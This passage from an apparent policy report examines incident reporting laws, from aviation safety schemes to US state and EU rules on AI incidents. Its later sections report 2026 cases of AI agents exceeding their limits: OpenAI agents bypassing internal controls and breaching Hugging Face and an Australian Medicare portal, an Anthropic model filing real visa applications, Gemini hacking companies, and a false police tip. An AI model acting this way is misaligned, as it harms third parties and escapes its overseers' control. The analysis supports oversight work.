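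Griffin promised at the hearing to release the edited data by the end of the year, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *NASA to Release Pilot Survey; Hall Urges Balance of Transparency, Confidentiality* (2007). NASA posted the data on 31 December. It had told the project team not to write an analysis, because a report could not get through internal review by that date. The public got a large set of survey answers with little help in interpreting them.

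Later reviews found that the FAA's doubts had some basis. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones. According to SpaceNews, its reviewers concluded that the results should not be used to assess the safety of US air travel. GAO judged the survey well designed overall but noted that several pilots could have described the same event. A near collision involves two crews, so such duplicates may explain part of the gap between the survey and official counts.

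Those flaws justified warnings about the figures, not years of secrecy. Outside statisticians could have identified the sampling problem much earlier if NASA had given them the data. The problem also affected some results less than others. A survey that included too many wide-body pilots every year could misstate how often an event happened but still show whether it was becoming more common. For example, answers about pilots leaving the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers changed clearly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The data were at least three years old when they were released.

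### "May publish", "shall publish" and "publish by"

A law's wording affects how much of this an agency can decide for itself. The table compares several provisions.

| Wording | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May publish | Anonymised reports of EU aviation occurrences | The Netherlands kept a law against making reported data public, and the EU court allowed such secrecy |
| Shall publish, with no figures specified | CISA's quarterly reports on cyber incidents | CISA can comply without giving the number of incidents |
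| Shall publish specified aggregate data | Yearly national reviews of EU aviation safety | Countries must give anonymised information on the types of occurrence, even if every report is secret |
| Shall publish each case | Large US health data breaches | The health department maintains a public list naming each organisation |
| Shall publish by a date | EU accident investigation reports, within 12 months "if possible" | Investigators who miss the date must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident |

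These schemes differ in more than their wording. For example, the organisations on the health list already had to warn their patients. Still, the Dutch case shows that permission to publish can have little effect when an authority prefers secrecy.

A law that requires an agency to publish also needs to specify what it must publish. Otherwise the agency can leave out figures that might embarrass it.

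Deadlines help, but agencies can miss them, as CISA did with its rule on cyber reporting. The EU's accident law handles this better by requiring investigators who run late to explain their progress publicly. NASA met its own deadline, but only by leaving out the analysis. A law could avoid that trade-off by setting an early date for the data and a later one for the commentary.

None of these provisions requires the authority to publish exposure. Even the EU's yearly aviation reviews, which must describe types of occurrence and identify trends, need not state how many flights took place. A country can therefore meet its legal duty without publishing an incident rate.

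## What reporting organisations fear, and whether secrecy brings in more reports

Lawmakers often defend secrecy by arguing that companies will report less if outsiders can read the reports. Whether companies do so depends on what they fear. The details that could expose a company to a lawsuit differ from those that could help hackers, and a regulator can often withhold the harmful details and publish the rest.

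### Five fears

Suppose the pharmacy chain whose AI agent doubled a patient's dose is deciding whether to report the case. The table lists the chain's possible fears and the published details that could justify each one.

| Fear | Details that could do harm | Details that would do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The date and place of the overdose, and the chain's own account of its mistakes | The number of overdoses at all pharmacies |
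| Penalties | Anything that alerts another regulator to a breach of its rules | Anything the regulators with power to fine the chain already know |
| Lost reputation | The name of the chain or its product | The same record without names, unless only a few companies fit it |
| Lost trade secrets | The agent's code and instructions, and perhaps the number of prescriptions it handles | The fact that it doubled a dose |
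| Help to attackers | The exact input that caused the error, until the chain fixes the fault | The type of error |

Even a bare count can matter in court if it covers a single product. A lawyer could use 30 earlier overdoses caused by the same agent to argue that the chain knew about the fault.

Hiding reports from the public does little to protect a company from penalties, because the regulator that receives a report is often the one that can impose a fine. A company that fears fines needs a safe harbour that binds the regulator.

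Publishing incident counts by company name can damage a reputation unfairly. The largest chain will probably have the most overdoses even if its agent is the safest, so a regulator that publishes names should also publish each chain's number of prescriptions. But a chain may regard that number as a trade secret.

### Why lawyers discourage written records

Fear of lawsuits can affect a company's records before any regulator asks for them. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and work-product immunity protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a cyberattack, an outside law firm often helps to hire and direct the technical investigators so that the company can claim these protections for their findings.

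*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined how this affects investigations, using 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

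Lawyers who allow a report usually help to write it. One asked for a report with no adjectives or adverbs. Several wanted to leave out security recommendations, because a company that carried out only three of nine could look negligent if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack.

Court decisions have made lawyers more cautious about putting findings in writing. In 2020 a federal court rejected a claim by the bank Capital One that privilege protected a report on its data breach. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before that ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes a similar decision in 2021 against the law firm Clark Hill, which had shared its report widely and used it in running the business. Decisions like this give companies a reason to keep findings away from the staff who could act on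 them.

Avoiding written reports also skews the evidence. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers were more willing to order a report if the company had strong defences, and less willing if its security was very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely. Some of the failures that others could learn most from are therefore the least likely to have a written report.

Regulators got more information when they had more power over the company. One law firm never gave regulators documents and answered their questions only orally. Many lawyers saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, because they thought it either lacked the staff to prosecute or punished companies regardless of how much they cooperated. A state insurance regulator had less trouble, because it could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence.

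Blocking lawsuits would not remove every reason for silence, because the lawyers also feared public leaks, regulatory investigations and insurers refusing to pay. The interviews, which did not include companies' in-house lawyers, can't establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Some interviewees suspected that specialist breach lawyers exaggerate the importance of privilege because it keeps them in charge of investigations.

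Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for what a company writes while responding to a breach. The privilege would survive even if the company shared the documents with regulators or insurers. To keep companies accountable, they would pair it with new duties, such as preserving server logs and other technical evidence for use in court. The protection in CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law, covers only the report itself, so a company could comply and still avoid writing down what went wrong.

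McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes a similar problem at AI companies. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped companies and governments would also collect and share incident data, but eight years later few had. People who sue for damages have to prove that they suffered harm, and a company's own record of AI harms could help them prove it. This risk has grown as courts have started to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

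Instead of incident records, many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. If a law required companies to report only "incidents", a company that never labels anything an incident might truthfully report none while holding thousands of complaints. A law that required companies to report specified kinds of complaint would be harder to avoid.

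McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it would not let the public count incidents. The motive McGregor describes is plausible, but the account is based on McGregor's experience and conversations and does not measure how many companies act on that motive.

### When silence is cheaper

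A company that cares only about money will report an incident if

chance of getting caught × penalty for silence > cost of reporting

If a company that hides an incident has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, hiding it costs $100,000 on average. The company will report only if reporting costs less than that.

The legal risk of reporting an incident may cost an organisation more than preparing the report. Suppose the pharmacy chain would spend $20,000 on staff and legal advice to file a report. It also expects the report to raise its chance of losing a $4 million lawsuit by five percentage points, which adds $200,000 to the expected cost. The chain decides not to report because the total expected cost is $220,000.

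| Change | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $220,000 | Stay silent |
| Raise the fine to $3 million | $300,000 | $220,000 | Report |
| Raise the chance of getting caught to 30% | $300,000 | $220,000 | Report |
| Stop the report from affecting lawsuits | $100,000 | $20,000 | Report |
| Publish the report without names, but let the patient's lawyers obtain the original | $100,000 | $220,000 | Stay silent |

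Removing names does not help this chain because it is worried about the lawsuit. A chain worried only about its reputation might report once the regulator promised to leave out its name, even if courts could still obtain the original.

The calculation depends on silence keeping the incident hidden. If the patient's family already knows about the AI agent and plans to sue, reporting adds little to the chain's legal risk. A company is most tempted to stay silent when nobody outside it has noticed the incident, and a regulator can learn of those cases only through reports.

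Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, account for the possibility that a company doesn't know it has suffered a breach. They use a principal–agent model, a standard way to analyse how one party can get another to act in its interest. In the model, a regulator can audit companies and punish those that failed to report, but an audit that finds an unreported breach can't show whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

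Suppose auditors find unreported breaches at 100 companies, 60 that hid the breach and 40 that never detected it. If the regulator fines every company $1 million, it collects $40 million from companies that didn't know they had been breached. If it excuses companies that didn't know, the other 60 will claim they didn't know either, and companies will have less reason to look for breaches. A smaller fine would reduce the penalty for the 40, but it would also do less to deter companies from hiding breaches. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be hard to find a level of punishment at which the law benefits society, even with optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses.

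Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), looks at how companies divide their security budgets. It predicts that companies with a duty to report will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although the duty can still benefit society under some conditions. Better detection would raise the reporting fraction, making the statistics more complete. But the number of reported breaches could then rise both because companies notice more of them and because weaker prevention lets more happen.

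These predictions assume that companies act rationally, and they are not measurements of what real companies do. A manager may report an incident out of professional duty, or hide one to protect a bonus even when hiding it is bad for the company.

### Denmark's 2001 aviation law

Denmark has some of the clearest before-and-after figures on confidential reporting. Journalists could once obtain pilots' safety reports on request, and prosecutors could use them. Air traffic controllers often did not report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up.

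According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a law that took effect in August 2001 made it illegal for aviation staff not to report and for the authorities to disclose a report. It also barred prosecutions based on a person's own report. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, adds that staff have to report within 72 hours and get no immunity for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

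The figures for controllers come from GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group that studied the Danish system. The figure for pilots comes from Denmark's own account.

| Reports | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic control | About 15 a year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation only | 15 in the previous year | 40–50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports on flight operations | Not given | Up by more than 75% |

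Reports from air traffic control rose about 65-fold, which greatly overstates the change in willingness to report. The 15 earlier reports apparently all described losses of separation, and reports of such losses roughly tripled. Most of the other 930 or so later reports probably described kinds of events that controllers had not reported before, such as technical faults and small deviations. Pilots already had a reporting form, which may be why their reports rose much less.

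Even the tripling can't be credited to secrecy alone. The aviation authority told each profession which events to report, and staff who failed to report one could be fined. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, introduced the scheme with an extensive briefing campaign. It also set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report from any computer and told them what the investigators had found.

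The law made it safer for controllers to report, and it also made them more likely to be caught if they didn't. If a controller lets two aircraft get too close, the pilots now have to report it too. According to SKYbrary, a pilot's report does not incriminate the controller as long as the controller also reports the event. A controller who stays silent therefore risks being found out and losing immunity.

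Denmark also published statistics, although it kept individual reports secret. GAIN Working Group E says lawmakers recognised the public's right to know how safe aviation was and required the regulator to publish statistics twice a year, based on de-identified data. Denmark mentions annual summaries and analyses, along with the action the authority took in response. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic. There were about 550,000 en route flights a year through Copenhagen's airspace under instrument flight rules, so outsiders could estimate a rate of roughly 1.6 air traffic reports per 1,000 flights.

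### Immunity without secrecy, and secrecy without immunity

Immunity stops certain people from using a report against the person or company that filed it, whereas secrecy limits who can read it. Someone who files a report could have immunity even if a newspaper printed it, and prosecutors could bring charges using a report that the public never sees.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System combines confidentiality with limited immunity. The large number of reports it receives is consistent with the claim that protection encourages reporting, but doesn't show which protection matters more. Even with both protections, the system missed about four in ten landings without clearance, if the estimate from NASA's pilot survey was right.

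Evidence from Europe mostly concerns prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after its pilots saw another aircraft. According to the aviation journalist Moxon, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cited the case in arguing that unwarranted prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture with few reports. In 2000 the authorities prosecuted three controllers over a runway incident at Schiphol two years earlier. Flight International also treated the Dutch air traffic control agency's experience after that prosecution as evidence that harsh punishment teaches staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

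*Procedural Justice for All*, an article on European civil aviation, notes that scholars have long considered criminal proceedings a major deterrent to reporting. This is a good argument for protecting staff from prosecution over honest mistakes, but it doesn't show that publishing a table of runway incidents would deter them from reporting.

New Zealand comes closer to separating immunity from secrecy. Its aviation authority can't use information from mandatory reports to prosecute, except in special circumstances such as false reporting or unnecessary danger to others. People who report can also ask the authority to remove their identity, but GAIN Working Group E found they rarely do. This suggests many care less about secrecy once they have some protection from prosecution.

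That conclusion covers only people who reported. Those most worried about exposure may have stayed silent, and the New Zealand authority itself saw a need for confidential reporting. It believed many people hesitated to report because the law still treated carelessness as an offence.

Confidentiality can also make reports less useful. The UK aviation authority would rather receive a confidential report than none, but warns that such reports may be harder to investigate. A senior official discusses the event with the person who reported it, records it without identifying details and destroys the original report.

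Most of the aviation evidence is about individuals, so applying it to AI companies requires some caution. A controller may lose a job or go to prison, while a company is more likely to lose customers or a lawsuit. The evidence best supports protecting the engineer who tells a manager about a failure. It is weaker evidence on whether the company needs secrecy when it passes that report to a regulator.

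### What hospitals suggest

Evidence from hospitals gives weaker support to the idea that secrecy would solve under-reporting. The US health department's inspector general found that staff often left events out of hospital records because they had not seen them as harm or did not normally record them. Clear definitions and training would probably help staff recognise which events are reportable, which confidentiality can't do.

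Fear of publicity may be one reason hospitals passed on only a third of the recorded events they had to report. They might also have misread the rules or lacked an efficient way to report. The numbers alone don't show which of these reasons applied.

To test whether publicity discourages hospitals from reporting, researchers could compare reports before and after a hospital scheme began publishing, using patients' medical records as an independent measure of harm. This would be better evidence than asking hospital leaders, who might sincerely expect publicity to discourage them but also have an interest in keeping errors private.

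### The case for publication

Publication could make a company safer by giving customers, investors and journalists a reason to press it for changes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to tell investors about their safety records, and AI companies reduced gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit revealed them.

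Neither example shows that companies would keep reporting honestly. An outside auditor can measure error rates without relying on the company to report them. When a mine operator records its own injuries, the total can fall because fewer people were hurt or because the operator recorded fewer of the injuries. Anyone evaluating a publication rule needs a measure of harm that the company does not control.

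Allmendinger and colleagues show how little companies disclose about AI incidents in the documents they already have to publish. Companies registered with the SEC must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers tested whether these descriptions covered the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems had caused.

They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted both the incidents and the filings into the same 24 risk types. In samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

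For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event and could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

This comparison favours companies, because it counts a general warning that AI may produce harmful content as disclosure. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the incident counted as covered because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned about that type of risk, even though the warning did not describe the event. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23, they revised a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

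Companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings had no matching warning before or after. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms mainly when someone can make them pay. Individual victims can rarely sue over damage spread across a whole society.

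The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings did fall, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, more warnings do not necessarily give readers more information. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings became less closely linked to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to issue them regardless of their actual exposure to attack. A regulator that wants incident data should therefore ask for dated events and counts, since a company can repeat a general warning every year.

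The study's incident databases depend on news coverage and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. The filings exclude private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The researchers also could not observe what each incident cost. A company may have left out an incident because it was too small to matter to investors, so the missing disclosures do not prove that anyone broke the law.

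The study's main limitation is that it did not test what happens when a regulator starts publishing incident reports. It shows that rules designed for investors leave out many harms to other people, and that companies rarely volunteer individual cases. Both findings support a separate duty to report AI incidents, but they don't settle how much of each report the public should see.

### How far the evidence reaches

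The evidence for confidentiality is strongest where a person could be punished for admitting a mistake. It is much weaker for hiding totals or de-identified records, and Denmark's reports increased under a law that required public statistics.

Some mandatory schemes collect many reports even though they publish companies' names, including the FDA's scheme for medical devices and the US health department's scheme for large breaches of patient data. These examples don't show how many more reports the schemes would receive if they kept the names secret.

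Some evidence suggests that publishing incident reports makes companies safer, but there is little evidence on whether it also leads them to hide more incidents. A regulator could test both effects by introducing publication in some regions or industries before others, and comparing the number of reports with an independent measure of incidents, such as hospital records or customer complaints. If reports fell while the independent measure stayed the same, publication probably discouraged reporting. If both fell, the products probably became safer.

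## What AI incident laws collect and what they must publish

California, New York and Illinois require companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and instead have officials write a yearly summary without company names. None of the laws expressly requires officials to put that summary online. The laws cover so few events that the first summaries may be almost empty, even though AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026.

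| Scheme | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can outsiders request reports? | What officials must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No | Yearly summary from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | DIGIT, a new state office | No | Yearly summary from 1 January 2028 |
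| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No | Yearly summary from 1 January 2029, in the May 2026 text of the bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Confidentiality rules apply | No public count required |
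| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days at most | National authorities | Confidentiality rules apply | No public count required |
| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Unclear | Nothing announced |

### Which events the states count

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a rewrite of the bill filed in May, defines a frontier developer as a company that trains an AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, an extremely large amount of computing power. Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. The governor signed the bill on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

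The May text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a loss of control of the model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

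A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

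An event that harms nobody therefore counts only if the model deceived its developer. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the three states use essentially the same definition. They add that no breakout (an AI agent escaping the environment meant to contain it) has clearly met it so far.

The pharmacy chain whose AI agent doubled a patient's dose of a blood thinner did not train the model, so these state laws don't require it to report anything. The model's developer would have to report the overdose only if it counted as a loss of control. An ordinary mistake by an agent doing its assigned job probably wouldn't count, even though the patient was injured. The laws therefore can't provide a base rate for everyday failures of AI agents.

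Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law on similar grounds. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has trouble observing what happens on other people's computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power self-spreading malware. Matias and Zhang argue that better reporting would involve the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI systems. They also object to using computing power to decide which models the law covers, and prefer to consider a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and where it is deployed.

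### Deadlines and legal protection

California's law, already in force, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and allow 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder for a company to delay reporting until it finishes investigating.

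In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority may not be the office that writes the yearly summary. The developer presumably also has to report to that office, but the wording of the California and New York laws leaves some doubt.

New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. These penalties are small for companies of that size, and a company that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit could easily find it cheaper to risk the fine.

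People can't sue a company for breaking the RAISE Act itself, but they keep their rights under other laws. Unlike CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law, the reporting sections in California and New York don't bar the use of a company's report as evidence. Both states withhold reports from journalists and researchers, but a court could still order a company to hand over its copy. Evidence from aviation suggests that protection from punishment encourages reporting at least as much as secrecy does, so the states may have kept the reports secret without removing the main reason companies don't report.

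### What the yearly summaries may contain

The reporting forms in all three states ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved internal use of the model

None of the forms collects the number of tasks the model had performed or the number of people who used it, so officials won't have the exposure figures they need to calculate a rate. They may also struggle to sort incidents by cause, because the only information about causes will be in a short free-text description.

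Each law requires "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that officials have reviewed since the last summary. Officials could satisfy that wording with a table of incidents by type or with a few general paragraphs. CISA, the US cyber agency, has similar freedom in its quarterly reports. The number of incidents in a summary also depends on how quickly officials work, since they can leave out reports they haven't reviewed. They have to review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public.

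The laws also forbid officials to include anything in their public reports that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, even if the public would benefit from knowing it. A state's total incident count should rarely cause any of these harms, but a cautious official could use the public safety ground to leave out almost any description of a dangerous failure. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymous description might reveal which company was involved.

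The laws do not require officials to say what they left out. Illinois's May text is stricter with developers, who must describe what kind of information they removed from a safety document they have to publish, and why, as far as they safely can.

California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, shows none filed yet. The state has apparently not released a count of the incident reports it has received. The AI law only requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the summary to the legislature and the governor, but it may well appear online, because the register has a column for a link to each report.

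New York's summary goes to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of one committee in each house. According to the act's findings, published by the New York State Senate, developers' disclosures should inform "the government and the public". The next finding, on incident reports, mentions only the government. The legislature seems to have viewed incident reports mainly as a way to warn officials.

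California could also receive fewer reports than its law suggests. A developer may comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as broadly equivalent or stricter. That document doesn't have to require reports to California, so an incident reported only to federal officials might be missing from the state's summary. Illinois's May text has the same weakness. New York avoids it by requiring developers to send copies of their federal reports to its office.

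The public may learn more from Illinois's audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish an edited version of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company follows the law's rules on safety plans, including its plan for identifying and responding to incidents. A published audit might therefore show that a company handles incidents badly without describing any particular incident.

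### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

The definition of a serious incident is in some ways broader than the state definition. It covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An attack that shut down a regional power grid could therefore qualify even if it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission also regards cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but its guidance on this is not binding.

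Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and essential services. The company that provides such a system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 applies regardless of how much computing power a company used to train a model, so it could cover many ordinary failures that the state laws don't cover.

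An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Authorities will probably receive few reports under Article 73 before those duties apply.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, particularly trade secrets and other business information. It doesn't seem to prevent the AI Office from publishing how many reports it receives, since a total would not normally reveal a company's secrets. But neither reporting article requires a public count. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed countries to keep all information from aviation incident reports secret, so a researcher who sued for AI reports could struggle to get them.

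### Three incidents in 2026

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. The breach happened during a security test, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance suggests that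 a cybersecurity breach is enough, in which case OpenAI had to report it.

The investigation may establish how much detail a company must give the AI Office, but other developers and the public won't necessarily learn from it what went wrong. GovAI points out that the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its internal investigation.

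A month's delay would have missed the deadline in all three state laws if the breach had been reportable, but it probably wasn't. No death or injury is publicly known, and the breach did not clearly fit any other part of the definition. The Australian government apparently learned of it because OpenAI decided to send an email.

The third incident caused the least damage but led to the strongest reaction in Washington. Anthropic told one of its models to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government and disclosed them publicly in October, up to five months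 after the first ones were filed. The State Department said it had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised.

Neither the state laws nor the EU's definition would clearly have required a report, because nobody was injured and there was no sign that the model had deceived Anthropic. Researchers would still want to know about such a case, since a similar mistake on a payment site or a hospital system could do real harm. Official statistics would also need a rule for counting these cases, because a regulator could count the 20 applications as one incident or as 20.

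These cases became public without any of the new state reporting schemes. In another case, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. GovAI says the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators.

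A short legal deadline would have helped most in the Medicare case, where OpenAI already knew about the breach. It would have helped less in another of Anthropic's incidents, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part, though rules on monitoring and keeping logs might.

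### The White House asks for reports

In August 2026, the White House presented companies with a framework for overseeing advanced models, but it contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The framework was also secret. Officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph it, so companies had to rely partly on memory for its contents.

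The visa applications led to a firmer approach. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

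The demand seems to have little legal force. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US law that requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm. A company may have to report if an incident exposes personal data or matters to investors, but a worrying discovery during testing often does neither. They mention a bill in Congress that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October.

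At that meeting the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after the meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It has not announced any plan to publish what developers report.

The next day, three federal agencies, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker was directing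 the agent.

Hoefer argues that the visa applications look much like a control incident. The Hugging Face breach probably qualifies too, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's controls. The Medicare breach would qualify if the agent similarly went beyond its instructions. The voluntary definition of a control incident fits the year's best-known cases better than the mandatory state definition does. The voluntary definition also includes near misses, which the agencies define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

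The practices ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and write a report before restarting the system. Companies can then share information with the three agencies. Those records could show which safeguards fail most often, as Hoefer hopes, but outsiders would benefit only if the agencies published some of the results. The agencies might well refuse a journalist's request for the reports, because US courts let them withhold confidential business information.

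The administration has also proposed some protection for companies that report. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a November meeting about how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), a summary of a think tank newsletter, the task force then recommended that agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

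This proposal is mainly for victims of AI-driven cyberattacks, so it might help a hospital that reported an attack by an AI agent but might not help the agent's developer. As summarised, it also limits action by regulators but does not mention lawsuits by customers or patients. But the administration wants to use legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A developer that expects to pay for its model's mistakes has more reason to prevent them, and also more reason to avoid describing them in writing.

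### Whether to require more reports

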